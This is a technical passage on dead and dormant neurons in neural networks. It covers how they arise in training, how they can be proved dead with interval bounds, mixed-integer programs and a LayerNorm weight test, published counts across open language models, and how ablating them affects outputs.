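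Effect measures also have limits. A ReLU neuron that is silent on an input has exactly zero effect on the output for that input, so ablation is no better than a firing count at revealing whether the neuron fires on inputs outside the sample. Testing neurons one at a time also misses joint effects, since a thousand neurons whose effects each fall just short of σ may matter a great deal together. The result of ablation also depends on the replacement value. Setting the constant SiLU neuron from earlier to zero shifts the output on every token, while setting it to its average changes almost nothing.

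### When silence becomes lasting

Wild and Anderson measured how soon in training an inactive neuron becomes dead. Their main model had six layers with 32,768 ReLU neurons each and trained for a million steps on web text. They counted a neuron as used if it fired on at least one token in a batch of 8,192.

Neurons that were silent early often switched on later, but this depended heavily on the layer. In the first batch, before any training, 12.5% of the last layer's neurons were silent, and nearly all of them (12.2% of the layer) later switched on. In the first layer, 3.0% were silent, and almost none of them (0.05% of the layer) switched on. This fits the earlier point that shifting inputs can switch a neuron back on, since the last layer has five others beneath it and the first has only the embeddings and one attention layer.

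Some of these neurons may be silent in one batch and active in another because they fire rarely, not because they switched on. By the 3/N bound, a neuron that fires once in 2,700 tokens can stay silent through a batch of this size, and correlated passages make that more likely.

Few neurons went silent in the first 8,000 steps, which include the highest learning rates. Many did soon afterwards, especially in the first layer, which ended with 13.3% of its neurons in use. Wild and Anderson argue from this timing that neurons fall silent as part of what the model learns, not because an unlucky step disables them. Cutting the peak learning rate to a third still raised the share of first-layer neurons in use to 37.4%.

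To test whether silent neurons had stopped firing for good, researchers took a model at step 50,000, when the share of neurons active in each batch had settled. They forced every neuron that was silent in one batch to zero for the remaining 95% of training. This removed about 30% of all neurons. Accuracy did not differ statistically from normal training, while masking a random 30% made performance collapse. One batch was therefore enough, at that point, to find neurons that the model could do without. The result doesn't show that all of them would have stayed silent, and average accuracy could miss the loss of a few neurons that are rarely active but useful. It also doesn't show exactly when this became true, since 50,000 steps was the only point they report testing.

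The number of silent neurons is also a poor guide to how wide a layer needs to be. In a second run, Wild and Anderson gave each layer only as many neurons as it had used in the first run. The first layer, cut from 32,768 to 7,455 neurons, again used only a fifth of them, and the model performed substantially worse.

### What a dead-neuron count must state

A reader needs the following to interpret a count or compare it with another.

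- Which units it covers. In work on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activations into interpretable features, "dead neurons" are features of the autoencoder and not neurons of the model. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, use the term this way.
- Which checkpoint it describes, or over which stretch of training the neurons stayed silent.
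- Which text it used: sources, languages, number of tokens and number of separate documents, along with the length of the pieces and the treatment of opening tokens.
- What it measured and where, for instance the gate's output or the full product in a gated layer.
- The threshold, and whether it is absolute or relative to the layer's mean or median.
- The highest firing rate that the silence still allows, with documents as the sample size if the firings are likely to cluster.
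- How many of the same neurons were dead on a different kind of text.
- What happened to the output when someone removed them, if anyone tried.
- Whether "dead" means silent on the tested text or rests on a proof that covers every input in a stated range.

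## Can a neuron be proved dead on every input?

A proof that a neuron is dead must specify the range of inputs it covers, because a ReLU neuron with any non-zero input weight fires on some input. Moving the input far enough along the weight vector w makes w·x + b positive, however negative b is. For an image classifier, the usual range is every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. For a language model, it is every token sequence that fits in the context. That set is finite, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already gives about 10⁴⁷ prompts of length ten. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a checker that can only run the model must try every sequence in the worst case. A practical proof therefore has to use the weights.

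### Interval bounds

The cheapest method replaces every number in the network with a range. If input j of a neuron lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, the neuron's highest possible score is

b + (sum of wⱼuⱼ over positive weights) + (sum of wⱼlⱼ over negative weights),

and swapping l and u gives the lowest. Applying the ReLU to both ends gives the range of the activation, which the next layer takes as its input range. A neuron whose highest possible score is zero or below is dead on the whole starting range. Bounding every neuron this way costs about as much as four runs of the network, according to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022).

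Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two first-layer neurons:

a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and a₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

Both scores run from −1 to 1, so both activations run from 0 to 1. Suppose a second-layer neuron P has the score a₁ − 2a₂ − 1.2. Its highest possible value is 1 − 0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so P is dead. For its neighbour Q, with the score a₁ + a₂ − 1.5, the same method gives an upper bound of 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which doesn't show whether Q is dead. At most one of a₁ and a₂ is positive at a time, so their sum is |x₁ − x₂|, which is at most 1. Q's score therefore never exceeds −0.5, and Q is dead too. The interval method gives a looser bound because it allows a₁ and a₂ to both equal 1, although both depend on the same two inputs.

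This error compounds with depth. Suppose each layer rotates a pair of values, p and q, by 45 degrees, with biases that keep every ReLU switched on. If p and q start between −1 and 1, they become (p − q)/√2 and (p + q)/√2, so the computed range grows by a factor of √2 per layer. Twenty of these rotations amount to a half-turn, which leaves the true range unchanged, so after 20 layers the computed range is 1,024 times too wide. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that this growth is exponential for layers that only rotate or reflect their input.

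Interval bounds are loose because interval arithmetic adds up the absolute effects of an input along every path. If an input reaches a neuron by one path with weight 3 and by another with weight −3, its true effect is zero, but the interval method allows the neuron to move 6 units in each direction for each unit the input moves. For small input ranges, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) gives the looseness of a classifier's output bound as the path sum of absolute derivatives divided by the true sensitivity. The interval bound is exact for every input range only under strict conditions on the signs of the weights. According to *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), two weight matrices whose product has d² entries meet these conditions only if 2d − 1 of the entries' signs determine all the others.

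Interval bounds never classify a live neuron as dead, but they miss some dead neurons, and in deep layers they miss nearly all of them unless the input range is tiny.

### Exact optimisation

A mixed-integer program maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A ReLU network fits this form. For a neuron with score z between l and u and activation a, add a switch s that is either 0 or 1 and require

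a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

The first and third constraints force a to be 0 when s = 0, and the second and fourth force a to equal z when s = 1. With one such set of constraints for every earlier neuron, a solver can search for the input that maximises a chosen neuron's score. If the maximum is zero or below, the neuron is dead on every input in the range.

The solver starts by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1. This can only raise the maximum, so if the relaxed maximum is negative, the neuron is dead. For Q, the relaxed constraints imply a₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and a₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2, so a₁ + a₂ is at most 1 and Q's score is at most −0.5. When the relaxed maximum is positive, the solver fixes a switch to 0 and then to 1 and bounds each case separately. The number of cases can double with every undecided switch, so the worst-case time is exponential in the number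 of neurons below the one in question. Stopping early is still safe, because a negative upper bound proves that the neuron is dead and any input with a positive score proves that it is not.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) used this encoding to test whether a small change to a test image could change a classifier's answer. They identified dead neurons as a by-product, since a ReLU that is provably off (they call it stably inactive) needs no switch. They ran interval bounds first, then the relaxed program only on neurons that these left undecided. On a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, this took 3.5 seconds per image, compared with 7.8 seconds without the interval step.

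The largest network had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10 images. When each pixel value could change by up to 8/255, 9,468 ReLUs were provably inactive, 1,906 were undecided, and the rest were provably active. In a digit classifier with 400 ReLUs, 257 were provably inactive. These counts are averages over test images, and each proof covers only a small box of allowed changes around one image. A neuron that is provably off near a picture of a 3 may fire on every 7, so perhaps only a few of these neurons are dead in the sense of the previous sections. The proofs are also sensitive to the size of the box. In one network trained to resist changes of 0.1, the number of undecided ReLUs rose sharply once the allowed change passed 0.102.

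In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) asked the harder question of whether a neuron is dead on every image with pixel values between 0 and 1, including noise. They trained digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 25, 50 or 100 neurons, 31 networks for each setting, and maximised each neuron's score over these images. Some networks had an L1 penalty on their weights, either at a strength that improved accuracy or at five times that strength.

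| Neurons per layer | Provably dead, no penalty | Penalty that improved accuracy | Five times that penalty | Seconds per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 of 50 | 4.2 of 50 | 10.8 of 50 | 28–29 |
| 50 | 0 of 100 | 15.1 of 100 | 29.4 of 100 | 103–112 |
| 100 | 0 of 200 | 29.7 of 200 | 61.6 of 200 | 385–456 |

Without the penalty, not one neuron in 93 networks was provably dead. The penalty makes weights orders of magnitude smaller than the bias, and a negative bias then outweighs anything the inputs can add. Deleting such a neuron changes no output on the stated range. The running time is the obstacle: doubling the width roughly quadrupled it, and most of it went on the second layer. (In the first layer no solver is needed, because the pixels vary independently and the interval bound is exact.)

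A year later, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, used a program that looks for one input that activates as many of the still-silent neurons as possible. It removes the neurons that input activates from the list and searches again. When even the best possible input activates none of the remaining neurons, all of them are proved dead at once. On CIFAR-10, this was a median of 183 times faster than the earlier method, and it handled networks with five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800. Serra and colleagues say that it does not extend to very large networks.

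The same paper tested labeling neurons by their activity on the training images alone, without the solver. This method labeled 32% of neurons in the digit classifiers and about 41% in the CIFAR-10 classifiers as always off or always on. Test images contradicted roughly 1% of these labels. That is encouraging for ordinary use, but it understates the errors because the test images are only a second sample from the same source, and a solver searching for counterexamples could find more.

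### Larger models

Recent work has extended proofs to larger networks mostly by restricting them to a small range of inputs. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026), for example, deletes neurons that stay off under small changes to an image, which shrinks the problem it has to solve. Methods that need a claim about all inputs tend to rely on data instead of proof. *Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) starts from neurons that are provably always on, but its practical version selects neurons by how often they fire on a dataset. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges neurons that behave almost identically on a batch of examples.

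Transformers are harder to handle because the mixed-integer encoding needs every operation to be piecewise linear, whereas attention multiplies variables, and softmax, normalisation and smooth activations are curved. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomials to track sets of possible values through these operations, which preserves some of the cancellation that intervals lose. The method ran on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, in about 2,700 seconds per input. It certified 41.1% of the cases there, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%, so the bounds were still loose.

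They certified how attention heads behave, but only in a small neighbourhood of a given input. At the radii they used for calibration, the neighbourhood extends 3–7% of the way to the nearest input with one token swapped, so it contains no other prompt. Beyond the first layer, the bounds also rely on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A direct extension to dead neurons would show that a neuron stays silent near one prompt, but not that it stays silent on all of them.

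### A test from the weights alone

Most transformers normalise the residual stream before each feed-forward layer, and this limits the layer's inputs however strange the prompt. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, takes the residual vector x of width d, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation. Call the result u. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ and adds a learned shift β. The neuron's score is

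z = w·(γ⊙u + β) + b = (γ⊙w)·u + w·β + b,

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. After the division the squared entries of u sum to d, or slightly less because of a small constant that prevents division by zero. So u is never longer than √d. A dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, which gives

z ≤ √d·‖γ⊙w‖ + w·β + b.

If the right-hand side of the bound is zero or below, a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every input. The bound does not depend on attention, the earlier layers or the length of the prompt, so it holds for any residual vector. Computing it takes one pass over the weights.

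*Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* describes normalised inputs as points on a sphere and each neuron as a flat boundary between an active side and a silent side. A neuron is dead on every input if the whole sphere lies on the silent side of its boundary.

The test can be made exact for LayerNorm. Subtracting the mean forces the entries of u to sum to zero, so the average entry of γ⊙w has no effect on the score, and we can subtract it before taking the length. Suppose d = 4, γ is 1 everywhere, β is 0 and w = (0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0). The basic test requires a bias of −0.75 or lower. Subtracting the average of 0.1 changes the weights to (0.2, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1), and a bias of −0.64 is enough. No condition weaker than this adjusted test works, because a long enough residual vector in the direction of the adjusted weights brings the score arbitrarily close to the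 bound.

Zhang and colleagues prove the special case of a neuron that reads a single entry, showing that a normalised entry differs from its shift by at most |γ|√(d − 1). Adding up these limits entry by entry would make the bound loose again, as with intervals. In the example, this method would require a bias of −1.04 to prove the neuron dead.

Even the exact test is hard to pass. If u pointed in a random direction, (γ⊙w)·u would have a standard deviation of ‖γ⊙w‖, so a neuron passes only if its threshold is at least √d standard deviations above the mean. In GPT-2 small, where d = 768, that is almost 28. A neuron with a threshold at 10 standard deviations would fire on fewer than one random direction in 10²³, yet it fails the test because an input in the direction of γ⊙w would still activate it. Real residual vectors are far from random, but the example shows how large the gap is between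 never firing in practice and being provably dead under this test.

A neuron with a smooth activation can be proved dormant but not dead, because its output never stays at exactly zero. An upper bound on its score still limits the size of its output. If the score of a SiLU neuron never rises above −10, for example, its activation never exceeds 0.0005 in magnitude.

### Why the test fails without biases

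Many current models have no biases in their feed-forward layers and use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean or adding a shift. Without β and b, the condition becomes √d·‖γ⊙w‖ ≤ 0, which holds only if every product of gain and weight is zero. Any other neuron fires on the residual vector x = γ⊙w, because the normalised version of x points along γ⊙w and gives the maximum score, √d·‖γ⊙w‖.

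Flipping the sign of x also flips the sign of the score, so exactly half of all directions activate any such neuron. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) notes that RMSNorm, unlike LayerNorm, removes no direction from its output.

Whether a neuron in such a model is dead depends on which residual vectors the earlier layers can produce. For example, the sparse models of Cetin and colleagues have no biases. If their normalisation adds no shift either, each dead neuron would fire on half of all directions, and it stays silent because the earlier layers never produce a residual vector in that half.

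A partial proof is possible for the first feed-forward layer. RMSNorm rescales x by a positive number, so the sign of the score is the sign of g·x, with g = γ⊙w. The vector x is the embedding of the current token plus the output of each attention head, and a head's output is a weighted average of vectors that each depend on one token (in models that encode position only in the attention scores). An average can't exceed its largest member, so

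g·x ≤ (largest g·e over all token embeddings e) + (sum over heads of the largest g·v over all tokens),

where v is the vector a head writes when it attends to a single token. If this sum is zero or below, the neuron is dead on every prompt of any length. *When to Stop Reusing* (2026) uses the same fact about averages to bound the inputs of layers in RMSNorm models. An ordinary neuron will seldom pass, because with tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, most of these maxima are positive. From the second layer on, the bound must also allow for everything the earlier feed-forward layers can write, and the looseness of interval bounds returns.

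The LayerNorm test uses only the neuron's own weights and the normalisation in front of it, so its proof still holds after any further training elsewhere in the model. A proof about reachable vectors no longer holds once an earlier layer changes, because the neuron's inputs may shift and switch it back on.

### Searching for an input that wakes the neuron

Showing that a neuron is not dead is much easier than proving that it is, because one prompt that makes it fire is enough. Such a prompt may turn up in sampled text, or an optimiser can search for one. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes a search of this kind for Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The search starts from eight random prompts of twelve tokens. At each step it takes the gradient of the target neuron with respect to every token, lists the 512 most promising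 replacements at each position, tries 32 single-token changes per prompt and keeps the best results. Eight different penalties on unnatural text keep some of the prompts readable.

After 300 steps, a run has scored about 77,000 prompts. One neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example" also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and even more strongly to "i.e. for example". A dataset would have to be very large to contain either string.

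A search for an input that activates a silent ReLU neuron has to increase the score z, because the activation's gradient is zero. The search also has to end in real tokens. An optimiser that moves freely through embedding space can find a vector that activates the neuron, but the nearest actual token often activates it only weakly. In a model without biases, such a vector exists for every neuron, so finding one is no evidence that real tokens can activate the neuron.

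Failing to find a prompt that activates a neuron does not prove that the neuron is dead on every input. When Thompson and colleagues ran their search 60 times on the "for example" neuron, changing only the random start, the highest activation found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Most runs could easily miss a neuron that fires only on an unusual combination of words. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) explain in *ContextBench* that a search that changes one token at a time gets stuck when only a coordinated change of several tokens would help. They periodically have a language model rewrite the candidate prompts, which allows larger changes.

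The miss rate of gradient search can be measured where an exact answer exists. Tjeng and colleagues compared a standard gradient attack with their solver on digit classifiers. On the network trained against the largest changes, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.4, the attack produced errors on 39.2% of test images, while the solver found that the true figure was 49.0%. The attack had therefore missed a fifth of the vulnerable images, even though the network was small and its inputs were continuous. Searching over discrete tokens in a large language model is harder, and no solver can determine how many activating prompts the search missed.

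## How many neurons are dead in current language models?

Published counts range from none to more than 70% of a layer, partly because the models differ and partly because the tests do. In models with many dead neurons, most are in the early layers, so dead neurons can be a small share of the whole model but a large share of one layer. Counting them requires access to a model's weights, so every figure here describes an open model or one that researchers trained themselves.

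Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, covered the widest range of model families. They counted dead neurons in the first, middle and last layers of six models, using yes/no questions, commonsense puzzles, online comments and film reviews. Their main interest was quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision). Reducing precision from 16 bits to 8 or 4 changed no count by more than about 0.1 percentage points, so the table gives only the 16-bit figures.

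| Model | Activation | Data | A neuron is dead if | Dead neurons | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 66 billion parameters | ReLU | Over 20 million tokens of mixed text | It is always exactly zero | Over 70% in some layers, all in the first half | Voita and colleagues |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | ReLU | Five task datasets | It is always exactly zero | First layer 23.35%, middle 0.24%, last 0.14% | Singh and Sajjad |
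| Phi-2 | GELU | Same five | It always stays within ±0.1 | First 21.51%, middle 0.00%, last 0.01% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Llama-2-7B | Gated SiLU | Same five | It always stays within ±0.1 | First 0.05%, others 0.00% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Mistral-7B | Gated SiLU | Same five | It always stays within ±0.1 | First 0.02%, others 0.00% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Qwen2.5, 3 and 7 billion | Gated SiLU | Same five | It always stays within ±0.1 | 0.00% in all three layers | Singh and Sajjad |
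| Rnj-1, 8.3 billion | Gated GELU | Four sets of web text, code and mathematics | Its updates and its activation both fall below thresholds | 5,626 to 5,633 of 524,288 (1.1%) | Dewulf and colleagues |
| Laguna-XS.2, 33.4 billion | Gated | Same four | Same two thresholds | 2,338 to 2,341 of the 8,192 in the first layer (28.5% to 28.6%) | Dewulf and colleagues |
| Small model, 30 million | GELU | None (weights only) | Its output weights are below a tenth of the layer's average | 0.9% | Sager and colleagues |
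| Sparse model, 1.5 billion, with an L1 penalty | Gated ReLU | One training step, about a million tokens | It is always exactly zero | Over 30%, averaged over layers | Cetin and colleagues |
| Small six-layer model | ReLU | One batch of 8,192 tokens | It is always exactly zero | 86.7% of the first layer | Wild and Anderson |

Voita and colleagues' count of dead neurons in the OPT models is the oldest of the large counts and still the most detailed by layer. They found a substantial share of dead neurons in the first half of the network and almost none in the second half. This pattern holds in nearly every model in the family, from 125 million parameters upwards. Larger models have more dead neurons, and their live neurons fire less often. Live neurons also fire least often in the layers with the most dead neurons. The exception is the 350-million-parameter model, which has no dead neurons.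 It applies LayerNorm after each attention and feed-forward block, while the other models apply it before.

Dewulf and colleagues examined two released models trained with Muon. Rnj-1, from Essential AI, has a dense feed-forward network in every layer. Over 90% of its dead neurons are in the first ten or so layers, and beyond layer ten, fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in each layer are dead. Laguna-XS.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small feed-forward networks called experts. Dewulf and colleagues found its dead neurons in the first layer, which is the only dense one.

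Both counts hardly depend on the text used to measure them. Rnj-1 predicts the mathematics set far better than ordinary web text (a loss of 0.215 bits per byte against 0.689), yet its number of dead neurons differs by at most seven between datasets. At least 99.8% of the neurons that are dead on one dataset are dead on all of them, and the percentage is about the same for Laguna-XS.2.

### Why the counts are hard to compare

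Two of the tests can give very different results on the same model. The exact-zero test from the OPT census would find practically no dead neurons in Rnj-1, because Rnj-1's gate uses GELU, which is almost never exactly zero. Dewulf and colleagues' test would find none in the OPT layers that have the most dead neurons, because the median it compares against is zero in those layers.

A fixed threshold is also unreliable across activation functions. Singh and Sajjad's limit of ±0.1 is the same for every smooth activation, but GELU and SiLU approach zero at different speeds. Apart from a narrow band around zero, a GELU neuron meets the limit when its score z is below about −1.5, while a SiLU neuron meets it only when z is below about −3.5. A neuron whose score stays between −3 and −2 on every input therefore counts as dead with GELU, where its output lies between −0.05 and 0, but as alive with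 SiLU, where its output lies between −0.24 and −0.14.

Singh and Sajjad suggest that Llama, Mistral and Qwen have so few dead neurons because they use SiLU. That may be true, but their test is also stricter for SiLU, and the table can't separate the two effects. The three families also have gated layers, where a neuron's activation is the product of two factors, and the test measures only one of them, the activation function's output. If the other factor is always close to zero, the neuron contributes almost nothing, whatever that output is.

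These percentages also have different denominators. The 70% for OPT is for the worst layers, the 28.6% for Laguna-XS.2 is for a single layer, and the 1.1% for Rnj-1 is for the whole model. Rnj-1 has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons. Its dead neurons would make up a little over 3% of each of the first ten layers if they were spread evenly over them, but about a third of one layer if they were all in it, which is close to the Laguna figure.

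Sparsity, the share of neurons that are silent on an average token, can be high even when few neurons are dead, because different tokens activate different neurons. It is 84% in the model that Cetin and colleagues trained without a sparsity penalty.

The table is not evidence that Muon leaves more dead neurons than AdamW, because no study in it trained the same language model with both optimisers and applied one test to both. Meta used AdamW to train OPT, Sager and colleagues used it for their small model in the table, and Cetin and colleagues used it for all of their models. These three results range from 0.9% of a whole model to over 70% of a layer, on three different tests, with an extra penalty in one case. Dewulf and colleagues make a narrower comparison, showing that Muon leaves more dead neurons than variants of Muon with balanced updates.

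Their counts for released models may include working neurons. Only current gradients can be measured in a frozen model, and a neuron that has learned a stable feature may receive gradients as small as a dead neuron's. The activation threshold excludes many such neurons, but probably not the rare, specialised ones. Suppose a neuron fires on one token in 100,000, at ten times the layer's median root-mean-square activation. Its own root mean square is 10/√100,000, or 3.2% of the median, which is below the 5% cut-off. Its gradients are also rare, so its updates may look negligible.

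OPT has many neurons tuned to a handful of tokens, so this worry is realistic. The near-perfect overlap between the neurons that appear dead on web text, code and mathematics is evidence against it, because a neuron for a programming keyword should activate on code. Some of these neurons could still respond to a language missing from all four sets. I think 1.1% is a fair estimate of the share of Rnj-1's neurons that do almost nothing on English text, code and mathematics, and an upper estimate of the share that do almost nothing on any input.

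### Why early layers?

Voita and colleagues attribute the concentration of dead neurons in early layers to a surplus of neurons there. Early layers mostly handle shallow, discrete patterns, such as particular words and short phrases. There are few enough of these that a wide layer can give some of them their own neurons and still have neurons left over. Later layers handle finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the available neurons, so none are left over. If this explanation is right, larger models should have more dead neurons, which is consistent with the census.

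The neurons that detect individual tokens only partly support the idea that early layers have more neurons than discrete patterns to detect. In the 66-billion-parameter model, no layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 different tokens, which suggests that each layer needs few of them. But each layer detects mostly tokens that the layers below it did not, so the model as a whole has detectors for over 10,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A layer with 70% of its 36,864 neurons dead has more than 25,000 unused, yet the layers above it detect tokens that it does not. Early layers could therefore have detected many more tokens, unless the model does better without detectors for most of them.

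Wild and Anderson's narrower model is a more direct test of the surplus explanation. If a first layer needed a fixed number of neurons, cutting its width to roughly that number should leave almost all of them in use, but their model's first layer still used only a fifth. The 350-million-parameter OPT model also fits the explanation poorly. Its early layers process the same words as those of the other OPT models, yet none of its neurons are dead, and the difference that Voita and colleagues point to is where it applies normalisation.

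Dewulf and colleagues argue that a neuron with weak gradients receives small updates from Muon, stays weak, and ends up contributing almost nothing. If so, its idleness is a product of training, and the layer may still have had a use for it. Their balanced optimiser, which scales every neuron's update to the same length, gives some support for this. The equal updates prove little because the scaling imposes them, but the running averages of the raw gradients also became nearly equal across neurons as training went on, which the scaling does not force. Neurons that Muon would have left weak were therefore receiving gradients about as strong as the others.

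This starvation explanation doesn't by itself explain why neurons die in some layers and not others. Rnj-1 was trained with Muon, and all 32 of its feed-forward layers have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the mechanism could operate in every layer. Yet only the early layers have a noticeable number of dead neurons, so something else must make the gradients more uneven there. Large groups of neurons can also die outside the early layers, as happened in layer 12 of one of Dewulf and colleagues' own models, which has 1.1 billion parameters and uses a squared ReLU.

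Muon also cannot explain the older counts. It dates from 2024, while OPT came out in 2022 and Phi-2 in 2023, and over a fifth of the first-layer neurons in both models are dead by Singh and Sajjad's tests. OPT uses ReLU, which has exactly zero gradient when a neuron is silent, so the neuron can stay dead without the optimiser contributing. Phi-2 uses GELU, which has no such region of exactly zero gradient, so a neuron that stays below the threshold could in principle recover.

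In Laguna-XS.2, the experts have fewer neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so Muon gives every neuron in them an update of the same size. Dewulf and colleagues report that these neurons are well used, as they had predicted. This result isn't decisive, because half of their test is the size of the update, and these neurons can hardly ever fail that half. Only the activations could reveal a dead neuron in the experts. Comparing the experts with the dense layer also mixes layer type with position, because the model's only dense layer is its first, where surplus and starvation would both produce dead neurons.

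The clearest evidence on how the two explanations relate comes from a toy addition network that Sager and colleagues trained on the same task at two widths. With 256 neurons, the network spread its output as if across about 154 equally strong neurons, or 60% of the layer. With 2,048 neurons, it spread its output as if across about 332, or 16%. Most of the added width went unused, as the surplus explanation predicts. But when they rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received a signal of the same size, the wide layer used 2,046 of its 2,048 neurons.

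The layer therefore needed only a few neurons to solve the task, but this did not force any neuron to be idle. The training rule determined whether the layer used only those few. These results come from a ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained using Adam with an L2 penalty, so the numbers will not carry over to language models, but the same pattern might. Early layers could have more neurons than they need and therefore weaker gradients for many of them, and the optimiser or the activation function would then determine whether those neurons become inactive.

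That reading also fits the effect of width on Dewulf and colleagues' models, where the advantage of their balanced optimiser over Muon grew steadily as they widened the feed-forward layers. If the extra neurons had been purely surplus, training them more evenly would not have helped. Part of the gain may, however, come from better updates to neurons that were never at risk of dying.

Early layers, at least, have low activity even without Muon or a penalty. Cetin and colleagues' unpenalised 28-layer model, trained with AdamW, has the fewest active neurons in its first few layers and the most around layer 13. Training a mixture-of-experts model with one dense layer at the bottom and another halfway up, once with Muon and once with balanced updates, would show how much of the rest is due to depth and how much to the optimiser.

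## What happens to the output when dead neurons are removed or rewired?

Deleting a neuron that outputs exactly zero on an input does not change the model's output on that input. Real cases are rarely this simple, because in a model with smooth activations a dead neuron's output is only close to zero, and in any model the neuron may fire on text that nobody tested.

### How much a removal can change

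A neuron with activation a and output weights w_out adds the vector a·w_out to its layer's output, and deleting the neuron takes that vector away. On any set of inputs, therefore,

change in the layer's output ≤ (largest |a| on the set) × (length of w_out).

For a ReLU neuron that stays silent on the whole set, the right-hand side is zero. Every later layer then receives the same numbers as before, so all the other silent neurons stay silent too. Deleting a thousand of them together is as harmless on that set as deleting one. (The last digits of the output may still differ, because the hardware can add up the shorter sums in a different order.)

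Removing a dead gated neuron with a smooth activation still changes the layer's output slightly. Dewulf and colleagues write the neuron's activation as SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where g holds the gate weights and u the second set of input weights. If the gate score is −5, the second score is 2 and the output weights have length 0.5, then SiLU(−5) is −0.033, the activation is −0.067 and removing the neuron deletes a vector of length about 0.03. Below −1.28, SiLU shrinks towards zero as the score falls. So if −5 is the highest gate score on the test data and 2 is the largest second score in absolute value, removal can't change the layer's output there by more than about 0.03. With a gate score of −1.28 and the other values unchanged, the deleted vector would have length 0.28.

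Whether a change of 0.03 matters depends on the length of the residual stream vector, because the next layer normalises the stream before using it. If the vector has length 50, the change is less than 0.1%.

Many such changes can still add up. Laguna-XS.2 has about 2,340 dead neurons in its first layer. If each wrote a vector of length 0.033 in an unrelated direction, the sum would have a length of about 0.033 × √2,340, or 1.6. If all the vectors pointed the same way, the length would be 78. Ablating the neurons one at a time would give 0.033 in both cases, so the whole set must be ablated at once to distinguish them.

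Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, measured this build-up in language models by setting the smallest inputs to each linear layer to zero, token by token. In the feed-forward output step, those inputs are the neurons' activations. Llama3-8B's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) was 6.75 with nothing zeroed, 6.88 with 25% zeroed, 8.34 with 50% and 11.62 with 60%. Going from 50% to 60% added more loss than the first 50% did. The zeroed inputs are not dead neurons, since an input that is small on one token may be large on the next, and half of all inputs is far more than any dead set. Even so, the results are a reason not to extrapolate from a small removal that went well.

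### Zero or the average

Ablation can replace a neuron's activation with zero or with its average over some data. With the average, the residual stream changes by (mean − a)·w_out, so what counts is how far the activation strays from its mean and no longer how far it is from zero. More generally, replacing the activation with any constant c gives an average squared change of

(variance of a + (mean − c)²) × (length of w_out)²,

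which is smallest when c is the mean.

The near-constant SiLU neuron described earlier is the clearest case. If its score stays between −1.5 and −1.1, its activation stays between −0.279 and −0.273. With output weights of length 0.5, zeroing it shifts the layer's output by 0.14 on every token, while fixing it at its average shifts the output by less than 0.002. Because mean·w_out is a constant vector, it can be added to the layer's output bias and the neuron deleted, with no extra parameters or computation. A layer without an output bias needs one added, but a single vector serves all the neurons removed from that layer.

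Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean is practically the same as zeroing it if the neuron fires rarely and strongly. The neuron in the earlier example fires at 5 on one token in 10,000, so its mean is close to zero. Both methods are almost exact on the other 9,999 tokens and wrong by about 5 times the output length on the token where it fires.

A dead neuron in a ReLU layer always outputs zero, so replacing its output with zero or with its mean has the same effect. For other neurons, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama question the habit of using zero in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They ablated random neurons in four models, replacing their activations with zero, the mean, the most common value (the "peak" of the neuron's distribution) or values taken from random other inputs. They reasoned that ablation does damage both by discarding what the neuron had computed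 and by pushing the residual stream away from the values that later layers normally receive. Only the second effect depends on the replacement value.

| Next-token accuracy with 50% of the neurons ablated | OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 55.05% | 60.05% |
| Most common value | 44.54% | 51.30% |
| Mean | 42.39% | 49.71% |
| Zero | 41.77% | 48.03% |
| Values from random inputs | 26–30% | 18–27% |

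Zero performed worst of the three constants in both language models, but by at most about three points, while removing the neurons lowered performance by at least nine points with any of the constants. In an image model, the three constants were statistically indistinguishable. The neurons in this study were also values inside attention layers, which have no activation function and mostly centre on zero, so setting them to zero was less disruptive than it would be for a constant SiLU neuron.

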